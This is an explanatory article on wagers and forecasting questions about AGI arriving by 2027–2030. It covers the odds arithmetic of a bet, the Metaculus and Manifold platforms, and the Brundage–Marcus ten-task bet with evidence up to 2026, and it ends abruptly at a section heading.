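# Public wagers and forecasting-platform questions on AGI by 2027–2030

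## What a dated bet on AGI consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI about as capable as people across most mental work. Researchers, company heads and commentators disagree by decades about when it will arrive. Since about 2020, some of them have tried to settle the disagreement through wagers with end dates and questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Short-timeline forecasters expect AGI, or comparably large effects, within a few years. Skeptics bet or argue that it will not arrive by the date in question, though many still expect it later.

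In January 2020, Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus users *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. According to the background text, as Metaculus worded it in 2023, Anthony asked because answers to expert surveys varied very widely. In one survey, half of the AI researchers gave a 50% chance of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth thought the chance would not reach 50% until 2100 or later.

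Definitions of AGI differ so widely that the claim "AGI is near" cannot turn out false until somebody fixes a test, a date and a judge. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, traced the claim to Fridman's definition, an AI that could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang added that the company need not stay that valuable. Few researchers accept that definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people, and the company's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly put the bar at $100 billion in profits.

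Money gives people a reason to be careful about what they claim. In *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok argued that a bet costs people more if they don't believe their own claim, so willingness to bet signals honest belief. Long Bets, a service that registers wagers lasting years or decades, rests on a similar idea. As Wired described it in 2002, anyone can challenge a person who makes a grand claim, and the terms stay public until the date comes. The AI skeptics Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) issued such a challenge in the Fortune article *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*.

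### The five parts

A complete wager needs a test, a deadline, an adjudicator, odds and stakes, and a way of paying. For example, suppose Dana expects AGI soon, Omar doubts it, and they decide to bet in January 2027.

Dana and Omar start with the test. An AI system must take over the bookkeeping of a small firm it has never dealt with and run it for three months without help, after which an outside auditor must find no error worth correcting. This leaves open whether one firm is enough and whether the owner may answer the system's questions. Dana and Omar write the answers down, and the result is their resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether the bet comes out yes or no. Real bettors face the same difficulty. Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent skeptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, set out ten tasks for their bet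 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024) and had to clarify two of them.

The deadline is 31 December 2029. Because a capable system might exist in December but not finish its three-month trial until March, Dana and Omar agree that the system must exist by the deadline and that the trial may end later. The word "by" can also be misread. In Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, a trader asked whether a release in July 2027 would count as "by 2027". It would not, because the market's creator meant before the year began.

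An adjudicator is the person or body that applies the criteria, and Dana and Omar choose a retired accountant whom they both trust. Dana stakes $3,000 against Omar's $1,000, which makes the odds 3 to 1. Each sends their stake to a lawyer on the day they sign, and the lawyer pays the winner within a month of the accountant's decision. They could have relied on each other's word instead, but the loser might have been unwilling or unable to pay three years later.

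### What the odds reveal

The break-even probability is the chance of winning at which a bet neither gains nor loses on average:

p = own stake / (own stake + other party's stake)

For Dana that is 3,000 / (3,000 + 1,000), or 75%, and for Omar it is 25%. The formula comes from a weighted average. Dana gains $1,000 with probability p and loses $3,000 with probability 1 − p, so her average result is 1,000p − 3,000(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0.75. If she is 90% sure of winning, she expects to gain $600 on average. The same calculation appears in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, where a person whose degree of belief in rain is x should pay at most £x for a bet that pays £1 if it rains.

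If both are betting to gain, Dana's acceptance therefore shows that she thinks the AI has more than a 75% chance of passing, and Omar's shows that he thinks it has less. The stakes would be the same whether Dana were 76% or 99% sure. Omar could put the chance at 70% and still expect to make $200 by betting against it, so his acceptance doesn't show that he thinks the test is out of reach. Marcus and Brundage give a similar warning about their own 10-to-1 bet, explaining that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

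An exact figure requires a price at which the bettor would take either side. *Interpretations of Probability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the classic analysis of degree of belief as the price at which a person would either buy or sell a bet that pays one unit if the event happens. Tabarrok wanted to apply this test to the forecaster Nate Silver, whose 2012 model gave Barack Obama odds of between 3 and 4 to 1 of re-election. Tabarrok wrote that Silver should be willing to let a coin toss decide which side he backed at those odds. Dana and Omar each wanted to back one particular side, so their bet doesn't give such a price.

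Even the floor and the ceiling assume that both bettors care only about the expected money and that the winner will collect. Suppose Dana is 80% sure that an AI will pass, but only 90% sure that, if it does, the accountant will recognise the success and the lawyer will pay. Her chance of collecting is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. That is below her break-even point, so she should decline the bet, even though she thinks the AI is more likely to pass than the odds require. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, some philosophers say that a betting price measures the chance that the event happens and the prize is paid, which may be well below the chance of the event alone.

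Tying up money for years can also raise the break-even probability. Long Bets takes both stakes when the bet begins, at least $200 a side and always at even odds, and treats them as donations. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* considers a ten-year bet of $1,000 a side, with investments growing at 7% a year. The winner's charity receives the stakes and half the growth, about $2,967 in all. A bettor who instead put $1,000 into a charitable fund would have about $1,967 to give away. The bettor therefore needs about a 66% chance of winning to break even, compared with 50% under the simple formula.

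People can also bet for reasons other than belief. A translator who expects AGI to destroy the market for translation might bet on its early arrival as insurance, without thinking it likely. Noah Smith, an economics blogger whose reply to Tabarrok appears in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, made the general point that the risk of a bet depends on how it relates to everything else a person owns. People may also bet to feign an opinion, and $1,000 means more to a poor bettor than to a rich one. Sometimes the event would make the winnings worthless, as with a bet that a man in Britain placed during the solar eclipse of August 1999, which would have paid a million pounds if the world ended.

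A single bet is weak evidence of who understands the subject better. The economist Bryan Caplan had won 14 out of 14 bets when he wrote *What a Bet Shows* for Bet On It. He grants that most individual bets carry little weight, but argues that the whole record is better evidence. Few people have a comparable record on AGI, because most of the dates set in AGI bets have not yet arrived.

### Bets, forecasting questions and markets

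Dana and Omar's wager is a private bet. If they publish it, as Marcus and Brundage published theirs, it becomes a private bet made in public. Two named people write the terms, choose the judge and bargain over the odds. Outsiders can hold them to the terms but can't take part in the bet.

Metaculus users have no counterparty and stake no money against one another, although some tournaments carry cash prizes. Each user enters a probability, or a spread of dates for a "when" question, and Metaculus combines the entries into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Only the site's administrators can resolve a question, and they liken its criteria to a legal contract. They can declare a question ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, or annul it if a key assumption has failed, and in either case nobody receives a score.

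Otherwise, forecasters receive a score based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely. The expected score is 28 points for entering 80%, 21 for entering 90%, and −34 for entering 99%, because the penalty for a confident mistake is so large. Mathematicians call such a rule proper, meaning that forecasters score best on average when they enter the probability they believe. A Metaculus forecast is therefore meant to show the forecaster's probability, while Dana's bet shows only a minimum.

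Forecasters gain little from reporting their true beliefs on Metaculus's AGI questions. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over a question's whole scheduled life and, if the question resolves early, counts the remaining time as zero. Its question on "weakly general" AI opened in 2020 and closes in 2200. If it resolved in September 2027, forecasters would have earned points for about 4% of its scheduled life.

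Manifold is a play-money market whose users trade in mana, which they cannot convert to cash. A share in the correct outcome pays one mana, so traders read a price of 0.61 as a probability of 61%. In the formula above, a buyer at that price stakes 61 mana against 39 and breaks even at 61%. A trader who thinks the probability is 70% has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. Large trades move the price more than small ones, whereas a forecaster's wealth has no effect on a Metaculus median. Anyone can open a market, and the person who opens it normally resolves it.

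### What each instrument counts as AGI

Several of the tests below are Turing tests, in which a human judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine without knowing which is which. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950.

The result of a Turing test depends heavily on the length of the conversation and the skill of the judges. Kahn notes that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman officially passed a live competition in 2014 despite having few of the abilities the test was supposed to detect. Bettors have therefore written detailed rules. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002), with stakes of $20,000 for charity, on whether a computer would pass by 2029. Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) sets out the conditions. Manifold's *AGI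 When?* refers traders to that wager for possible testing criteria and equates AGI with passing a "high quality, adversarial" version of the test, in which the judges try to expose the machine.

Other bets and questions define AGI differently. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2030?* gives a general description of humanlike ability and no list of tests. The Hendrycks market uses a scale that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues published in 2025. The scale covers ten areas of mental ability, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% on it. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 on AGI by the end of 2025, defining it as an algorithm as good as Taelin at proving theorems in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematics. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the forecast false. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a market offered through a cryptocurrency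 wallet, requires only an official announcement by a company that it has achieved AGI, though a claim of "AGI-level" would not be enough.

Metaculus has a harder question on "general" AI, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies. The criteria include a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. Manifold traders have also bet on whether a system that met all the criteria would count as general AI. In *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the price stood at 76% for "too weak", though only seven people had traded.

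| Parties or platform | Year made | Deadline | Test | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapor and Kurzweil, on Long Bets | 2002 | 2029 | A computer passes a Turing test under agreed rules | Human judges in the test |
| Anthony, weak AGI question on Metaculus | 2020 | None; closes in 2200 | One system meets a fixed list of tests | Metaculus administrators |
| Metaculus, general AI question | 2020 | None; users forecast a date | One system meets a harder list, including robotics | Metaculus administrators |
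| Marcus and Brundage | 2024 | End of 2027 | AI can do 8 of 10 mental tasks | Panel chosen by both |
| Manifold, Hendrycks market | 2025 | A series of years | Score above 95% on the Hendrycks scale | Market's creator |
| Manifold, AGI before 2030 | By 2025 | Before 1 January 2030 | Someone creates and announces a system of humanlike general ability | Market's creator |
| Manifold, *AGI When?* | – | None; traders forecast a year | An AI can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test | Market's creator |
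| Solflare, company claim | – | Before 2029, 2030 or 2031 | A company officially announces that it has achieved AGI | Market's operator |

One event can settle some bets and questions and leave others open. A chatbot that convinced determined judges it was human could settle *AGI When?* but not the general AI question, which also requires robotics. A press release could settle the Solflare market in the same week that Brundage lost his bet with Marcus. Metaculus users allow for such differences. At one point in 2026, their community prediction was September 2027 for the weak AGI question and November 2030 for the general one.

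## The Brundage–Marcus bet: ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published their bet on 30 December 2024. If AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges will decide.

Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and has made predictions about the limits of neural networks since 2001. Brundage worked at OpenAI for six years, most recently as senior advisor for AGI readiness, and left in October 2024. Their bet is about how fast AI will improve, and they note that it doesn't show whether either wants AGI. Brundage thinks very rapid progress is the default but would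 like "brakes" on it. Marcus worries about rapid progress without matching progress on aligning AI with human values.

At these stakes, Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%, and Marcus breaks even at about 9%. After publication, the two added the note warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. In it, they also describe the bet as a trackable test of views Brundage had already stated. Each man has pledged to donate his full stake whoever wins, so charities will receive $22,000, and the winner will choose which ones.

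### Marcus's earlier offers to Elon Musk

Marcus wrote most of the ten tasks before Brundage was involved, for two bets that he offered to Elon Musk. At the end of May 2022 Musk wrote on Twitter that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, replied with an offer of $100,000 and a list of five things that he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029:

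- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it;
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description;
- convert mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five. Marcus argued that one or two successes would not justify the word "general". In June 2024 he clarified that a single system had to achieve all three.

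Marcus had drawn up the list with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, adapting something they had just written for a person working with Metaculus. Marcus had proposed a version of the film task in The New Yorker in 2014. Within days, the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the original $100,000 stake, and further backers brought the total to $500,000, as Wadhwa and Marcus reported on 3 June. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet next to the one between Kapor and Kurzweil. Musk had not replied by 7 June, according to an update Marcus added to the letter that day.

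Marcus also wrote in the letter that he expected to win because systems trained on lots of data do well in common situations and badly in rare ones, so a few impressive demonstrations can make a problem look much easier than it is. His example was a Tesla that had recently crashed into a $3 million jet in a mostly empty airport while driving itself to its owner. He also doubted that seven years would be enough to invent the missing techniques and combine them into a working product. Several tasks in the later bet reflect his concern about rare situations. They call for a film the AI has never seen, or almost any new video game, so that it can't rely on familiar examples.

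Musk made a stronger prediction in 2024, when he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it. Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh then offered to raise the stake to $10 million. This bet had no scoring threshold, so Marcus and Hankejh could have won by finding one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not.

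A few days later Marcus published fourteen candidates. Eleven were things ordinary people do, such as babysitting in an unfamiliar home or learning a new video game. The other three were things some of the most skilled people occasionally achieve: Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries. Marcus said he might be wrong about a few but doubted that AI could do all fourteen by the end of 2025. Musk did not take this bet either. The Wall Street Journal asked his staff about it and got no answer. Marcus wrote that in Musk's place he would have declined too, because the claim was so strong.

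### The ten tasks

The bet with Brundage combines four of the five tasks from 2022 with seven of the fourteen from 2024. The total is ten tasks because the film task was on both lists. Marcus and Brundage left out all physical tasks, including cooking, driving, cleaning and looking after children, because they didn't want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

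Brundage and Marcus describe four of the ten tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as requiring the ability of human experts, and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans.

| Level | What AI must be able to do | Marcus's earlier list |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Watch a mainstream film it has not seen before, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters | 2022 and 2024 |
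| Ordinary adult | Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions about them, including about things the author only implies | 2022 |
| Ordinary adult | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | 2024 |
| Ordinary adult | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | 2024 |
| Expert | Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | 2024 |
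| Expert | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert | 2022 |
| Limit of human ability | Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | 2024 |
| Limit of human ability | Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human involvement | 2024 |
| Limit of human ability | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | 2024 |
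| Limit of human ability | Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that a computer can check | 2022 |

For the film and the novels, the AI may not read reviews or similar material first. For the coding task, it may not simply combine code from existing libraries.

The tasks differ in how much error they allow. An obituary must contain no "obvious" inventions, which leaves room for a small mistake, while a single invented case would spoil a legal brief. The coding standard is harder to apply because testing can reveal bugs in a 10,000-line program but can rarely show that there are none. The judges will have to decide how much testing is enough. They will also have to decide how many films, novels or games to try, because Marcus and Brundage fixed a number of trials only for the mathematical proofs.

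An AI's work has to be of Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel caliber in the judges' opinion, but it does not have to win the prize. The bet with Brundage also requires "little or no human involvement", a phrase that was not in Marcus's 2024 list. Under this condition, a book does not count if a skilled author heavily rewrote an AI's first draft.

### Two amendments

Marcus and Brundage amended the biography task to require the length and quality of a New York Times obituary. This gives the judges a standard for comparison, but it also makes the task harder than its place on the list suggests, because professional journalists write those obituaries and most adults could not match them.

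The change to the mathematical task was larger. Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose, leaving out steps that a trained reader can fill in. Before a computer can check a proof, somebody must rewrite it in a formal language so that every step follows from definitions and theorems the computer already has. Libraries of formal mathematics store these but cover only part of the subject. A new paper may rest on a dozen older ones that nobody has formalised, and each of those may rest on others. The original task covered "arbitrary" proofs, so an AI might have had to formalise decades of earlier work before it could start on a new paper.

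The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the structure of this challenge and discussed them with Davis, who had framed it. Marcus and Brundage then limited the task to proofs that quote only theorems and definitions already in the libraries. A proof may also depend on other papers, as long as the AI can work back to the libraries by reading at most N additional pages. Marcus and Brundage left N to be announced later, and had not announced it as of June 2026. The AI passes if it converts 20 out of 20 such papers from different areas of mathematics, though the judges have final discretion.

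The amendment makes each paper easier to convert but requires the AI to convert all 20. If an AI could convert 95% of eligible papers, its chance of converting 20 chosen at random would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It would need a success rate of about 97% to have an even chance of passing, and at 99% its chance would be about 82%. A larger N would admit papers that depend on more unformalised work, and the AI could fail the task because of a single such paper.

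### How the judges are to decide

The panel will decide whether each task was technically feasible at modest cost by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A task can count as feasible even if nobody has sold a product that does it or tried to build one. The two didn't want AI to fail a task merely because no company saw a commercial reason to try it.

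For example, suppose nobody has built a system for playing unfamiliar video games by December 2027. In early 2028, three engineers spend two weeks connecting an existing AI model to new games, and it plays them well. The judges could count the task as done, since the model existed before the deadline and the work cost little. If the engineers had to train a new model for $50 million first, the judges would probably reject it.

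This rule helps Brundage, because the lack of a demonstration doesn't automatically count against him. It probably helps him less with the book, the screenplay and the scientific discovery, for which he will probably need to show the judges actual works. They can test an AI on twenty new films in an afternoon or two, but they would be hard to persuade that AI could have written a Pulitzer-caliber novel if none existed.

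The limit of ten person-weeks also has to fit with the condition of "little or no human involvement". Presumably people may spend the time setting up the system but may not write or edit the text. Marcus and Brundage don't address cases in between. For example, an editor might have an AI write 200 novels and submit the best one. The panel would have to decide whether the editor's literary judgment in choosing it was too much involvement.

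The bet does not allow ten completely separate systems to do one task each, though some tailoring to each task is acceptable. Marcus and Brundage compare this tailoring to how people learn, since nobody expects a person to write an Oscar-caliber screenplay without having seen a film. One AI model that uses a legal database for briefs and a game controller for video games would probably qualify, but a program built at great expense only to convert mathematical proofs probably would not. The terms are less clear about a result that depends on two or three models from different companies. The judges may also rule on how general the successful systems are.

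That is looser than Marcus's offer to Musk, which required a single system. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, supports the stricter version. The society cautioned that abilities shown by several AI systems together are not necessarily abilities of any one of them.

The judges may consult anyone they like and may take months to decide, so the result might not come until well into 2028. Marcus and Brundage have to agree on the judges, but they have not said how many there will be, when they will choose them, or what will happen if they can't agree. As of June 2026 the published terms did not name any judges, and there appears to have been no announcement since.

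The delay could make it harder to agree on judges. In December 2024 neither man knew what AI would be able to do three years later, so neither could be sure which judges would favour him. By late 2027 many suitable people will have published opinions of the systems being judged, and each man will be able to refuse candidates who seem likely to rule against him. The panel has so much discretion that a single appointment might change the result.

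Nobody has the authority to mark a task as done until there is a panel, but Marcus has occasionally given his own view. *2025 in AI predictions* records his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them.

### The arithmetic of eight out of ten

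Brundage wins only if AI completes at least eight of the ten tasks. If the judges reject the book, the screenplay and the scientific discovery, Marcus wins even if AI completes the other seven.

If AI passes all six of the tasks for ordinary adults and experts, Brundage needs two of the remaining four: the mathematical proofs, a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a Nobel-caliber discovery. He needs only one of the last three if AI passes the proof task, but two if it fails, perhaps because it converts only 19 papers out of 20.

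One failure among the six easier tasks has the same effect. If the judges find that AI code still contains too many bugs, for example, Brundage has five passes instead of six. Even if AI also succeeds at the proofs, he would still need two of the book, the screenplay and the discovery.

| Failures among the six ordinary and expert tasks | If AI passes the proof task | If AI fails the proof task |
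|---|---|---|
| None | Brundage needs one of book, screenplay and discovery | He needs two of them |
| One | He needs two of them | He needs all three |
| Two | He needs all three | Brundage loses |
| Three or more | Brundage loses | Brundage loses |

A simple calculation shows how much one failure would cost him. Suppose AI is certain to pass the proofs and the six easier tasks, and has the same chance q of passing each of the other three, independently. Brundage wins unless it fails all three:

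chance of winning = 1 − (1 − q)³

He breaks even at a 91% chance of winning, which requires q to be about 55%. If AI fails one of the easier tasks, he needs at least two of the three, so his chance of winning becomes 3q² − 2q³ and q must be about 81%. If it fails two, he needs all three, so his chance becomes q³ and q must be about 97%.

The results would not really be independent. An AI that can write an outstanding novel has some of the skills needed for an outstanding screenplay, and a judge who finds machine-written fiction lifeless may reject both. If the book and the screenplay always passed or failed together, Brundage would have one chance instead of two. Even with no other failures, he would then need q to be about 70% to break even.

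The threshold in Marcus's 2022 offer was much lower. Musk could have won with the film, the novel and the code, without any work at the limit of human ability. In early January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave Brundage a 17% chance. A related Metaculus question, on whether more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030, stood at 96%. The extra two years explain part of the gap. Forecasters could also expect Brundage to lose while expecting rapid progress on much of the list. They gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, and a 90% chance for mathematical proofs.

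### Do the hardest tasks test more than AGI?

A reader objected in a comment below the bet that very few people can write a Pulitzer-caliber book or make a Nobel-caliber discovery. The reader expected AI to be much smarter than the average human by 2027, but thought an AI that could do so would be well beyond their idea of AGI and close to superintelligence. They concluded that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

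The history of the tasks supports the objection. Marcus first listed the book, the screenplay and the discovery in reply to Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human. They were fair tests of that prediction, since an AI that can't match the best novelists is not smarter than every person at everything. AGI in the usual sense is a lower standard. Marcus and Brundage describe the two sources of their list as criteria for AGI and for intelligence on a par with leading humans. Because of the threshold, Brundage can't win if AI meets only the lower standard.

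Brundage could owe $20,000 even if AI reaches a level that many people would call AGI. He would lose if, at the end of 2027, AI could follow any film or novel, write obituaries fit for The New York Times, learn new games, draft sound legal briefs, produce large programs without bugs and formalise mathematics, but its novels, screenplays and scientific discoveries were merely good.

Marcus and Brundage agree that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence, but they make no similar claim about fewer than eight. If the tasks demand more than AGI requires, as the reader objects, a win for Marcus might mean only that AI had not equalled the best writers and scientists. The objection does little to weaken the evidence from a win for Brundage, since an AI that exceeded the requirements for AGI would presumably also meet them.

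A win for Brundage would be open to a different objection, because he and Marcus excluded physical tasks. The 2022 list included working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the general AI question on Metaculus includes robotics. Someone who thinks AGI must be able to do physical work could accept that Brundage had won and still deny that AGI had arrived.

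## How far AI had met the ten tasks by December 2026

Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, wrote on 2 September 2026 that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He was replying to a new forecast Musk had made two days earlier, that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. If Musk is right, Brundage will win, because all ten tasks are digital. Marcus offered Musk another $1 million bet and again got no reply.

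Some earlier counts were slightly higher. *2025 in AI predictions*, posted on the forum LessWrong, lists the reading task as one that AI could "perhaps" pass by the end of 2025. It still scores Marcus's forecast that no system would solve more than four tasks as correct. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus also scored his forecast as correct and added that perhaps no system had solved any. Brundage appears not to have published a count in 2026. In 2025 he expected, "very roughly", something clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027.

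Marcus counted tasks that AI had visibly solved, but the judges will ask what was feasible within the suggested $1 million and ten person-weeks, so a task could pass even if nobody had tried it when Marcus wrote. He also wrote before most of the year's results in mathematics, which are relevant to two of the ten tasks.

### Films and novels

Current models can take in a whole novel at once. A novel of 100,000 words comes to about 130,000 tokens, the words or pieces of words that models process. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported the results of a test OpenAI ran on its own model, GPT-6 Astra, which had to find eight items hidden in long texts. It scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of up to a million tokens.

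The task requires answers "going beyond the literal text in ways that would be clear to ordinary people", so a model must do more than find details. If a widow in a novel washes two cups every evening, most readers will understand that she has not accepted her husband's death, even if the author never says so. A retrieval test would show that the model can find the passage about the cups, but the judges also need to know whether it can explain why she washes two.

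The judges could cheaply test whether Astra can reliably answer questions about new novels. At $10 per million input tokens, reading a 130,000-token novel costs about $1.30. Asking ten questions about each of 20 novels, with a fresh reading for every question, would cost about $260 plus a little for the answers. The novels would have to be newer than the model's training data, and the judges would have to switch off web search so that the model could not read reviews. They would also have to choose a pass mark, because Marcus and Brundage wrote "reliably" without giving a number.

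Given Astra's scores and the low cost of a trial, Brundage is more likely to lose here over a subjective dispute about a single answer than because novels are too long or difficult for AI.

The film task is harder to judge from this evidence. Much of a film's meaning is in its pictures, sound and timing, so a model that can follow a transcript might still miss a glance between two characters. The model must also "know when to laugh", which the judges could test by asking it to mark the funny moments in a new comedy and comparing them with the laughter in a recording of a cinema audience.

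The summary of the film must not include "anything that didn't actually happen". A summary with one invented line of dialogue would fail under a literal reading. But a person who had just left the cinema might make the same mistake, and Marcus and Brundage describe this as a task for ordinary adults. The panel will have to decide whether to hold AI to the literal wording or to the standard of an attentive viewer.

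### Obituaries and legal briefs

Marcus's most general complaint about AI is that it makes things up. In September 2026 he gave this as his first example of a problem that machines still struggle with and smart people can usually avoid. If he is right, AI could fail both the biography and legal tasks, but a developer can do much more to prevent invented cases than invented biographical facts.

The bet allows some tailoring, so a developer could connect a model to a legal database and have it check that every cited case exists before the brief is submitted. The check matters because even a low error rate can make a mistake likely over many citations. Suppose the judges ask for ten briefs with 20 citations each, and a model invents one citation in 200 on average. The chance that all 200 citations are real is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the database check catches 95% of the invented citations,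 the chance rises to about 95%.

Such a check can't show whether a real case supports the argument, or whether the brief is "cogent" and "persuasive". To assess that, the bet's judges could ask retired judges to compare briefs by lawyers and by AI on the same dispute, without telling them who wrote which.

The task forbids only "obvious hallucinations that aren't grounded in reliable sources", and it is unclear which errors count as obvious. If an AI writes that a botanist studied in Leiden when she studied in Utrecht, most readers won't notice, and a fact-checker may need a day to find the error because there is no complete record of a person's life to check against. A lenient panel might count only errors that an ordinary reader would spot, while a strict one might use the standards of a newspaper's fact-checkers.

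Marcus expected GPT-6 Astra to do best in domains where someone can check the answers. The legal and obituary tasks fit that expectation. Citations are easy to verify, so the legal task looks closer to a pass than the obituary, even though Marcus and Brundage put the legal task at expert level.

### Unfamiliar video games

The evidence for the video-game task is more direct. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that ARC Prize released in March 2026, puts an AI into small game-like worlds that it has not seen before, where it must work out the rules by acting. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9% with a harness that OpenAI built. Willison gives the costs as $26,000 and $19,000 respectively.

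The higher score is the fairer one for Marcus and Brundage's bet. OpenAI's harness keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long sessions, so the model can build on what it has already worked out. A person learning a game also remembers the last move, and the harness, as Willison describes it, contains nothing about any particular game. Marcus and Brundage ruled out systems built at unreasonable cost for a single task, but $19,000 is only about 2% of the suggested budget.

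ARC Prize also reported that Astra did better than people on 96% of the levels, which is good evidence that it can "solve original puzzles". Marcus called the result impressive and took some credit for it. He had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra had kept compact notes on the layout and controls of each game. He thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

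The task requires AI to learn "almost any new video game", but ARC-AGI-3 covers only a narrow kind. Results from commercial games are more mixed. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about the future of AI, scored ten of its forecasts for the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June another Claude model, Fable, finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which the blog considers close to the time a typical ten-year-old would need.

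Fifty hours is longer than the "few minutes or hours" in the task, but the task only requires AI to master the basics, which a player has to do long before finishing the game. A bigger problem is that the Pokémon games are decades old and guides to them are all over the internet, so a model may have learned much of the game before it started to play.

Slay the Spire 2, a card game, is a better test because people have written less about it. AI agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. Six wins might count as mastering the basics, but the agents used a harness heavily optimised for this one game, which makes them closer to the single-task system that Marcus and Brundage wanted to exclude.

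The judges could settle the question by giving one general harness a few hours with each of a dozen different kinds of games released in late 2027. AI would probably do well at puzzle and turn-based games, judging by the results from 2026, but none of those results shows how it would do at a fast action game. The judges would also have to decide how many failures "almost any" allows.

### Ten thousand lines without a bug

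How hard it is for an AI to write a long program depends on what it has to work from. The easiest case is a port, in which engineers have a working program and want the same thing in another language. The old program defines exactly what the new one should do, so the engineers know that something needs attention whenever the two behave differently.

The bet requires AI to start from a "natural language specification" or from conversations with "a non-expert user". Suppose a librarian asks for a lending system. She explains loans and fines but forgets to say what should happen when a reader returns a book that two other people have reserved. The AI has to notice the gap and either ask her or make a sensible choice. A successful port of existing software, however long, wouldn't test this ability, because the old code would already contain an answer.

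Computer games offer some evidence of how well AI can write programs from short descriptions. Planned Obsolescence judged that a good general harness could probably turn a one-paragraph prompt into a simple story game with two hours of play, about as good as the worst ones people buy. It added that most of the AI-made games on sale had probably involved more human revision than that. A game at that level can be acceptable with a few faults, whereas the bet's program has to be "bug-free".

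The judges may accept a program that passes all the tests they can think of, or they may allow as many bugs as careful professionals would leave. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an October article in Ars Technica about a study of coding agents. The agents produced more code but did not increase the amount of finished software, because people could not review the code fast enough. Companies evidently still wanted a person to check it. They might have wanted this because of real errors or out of ordinary caution, so it is only weak evidence that AI fell short on this task.

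### Published proofs

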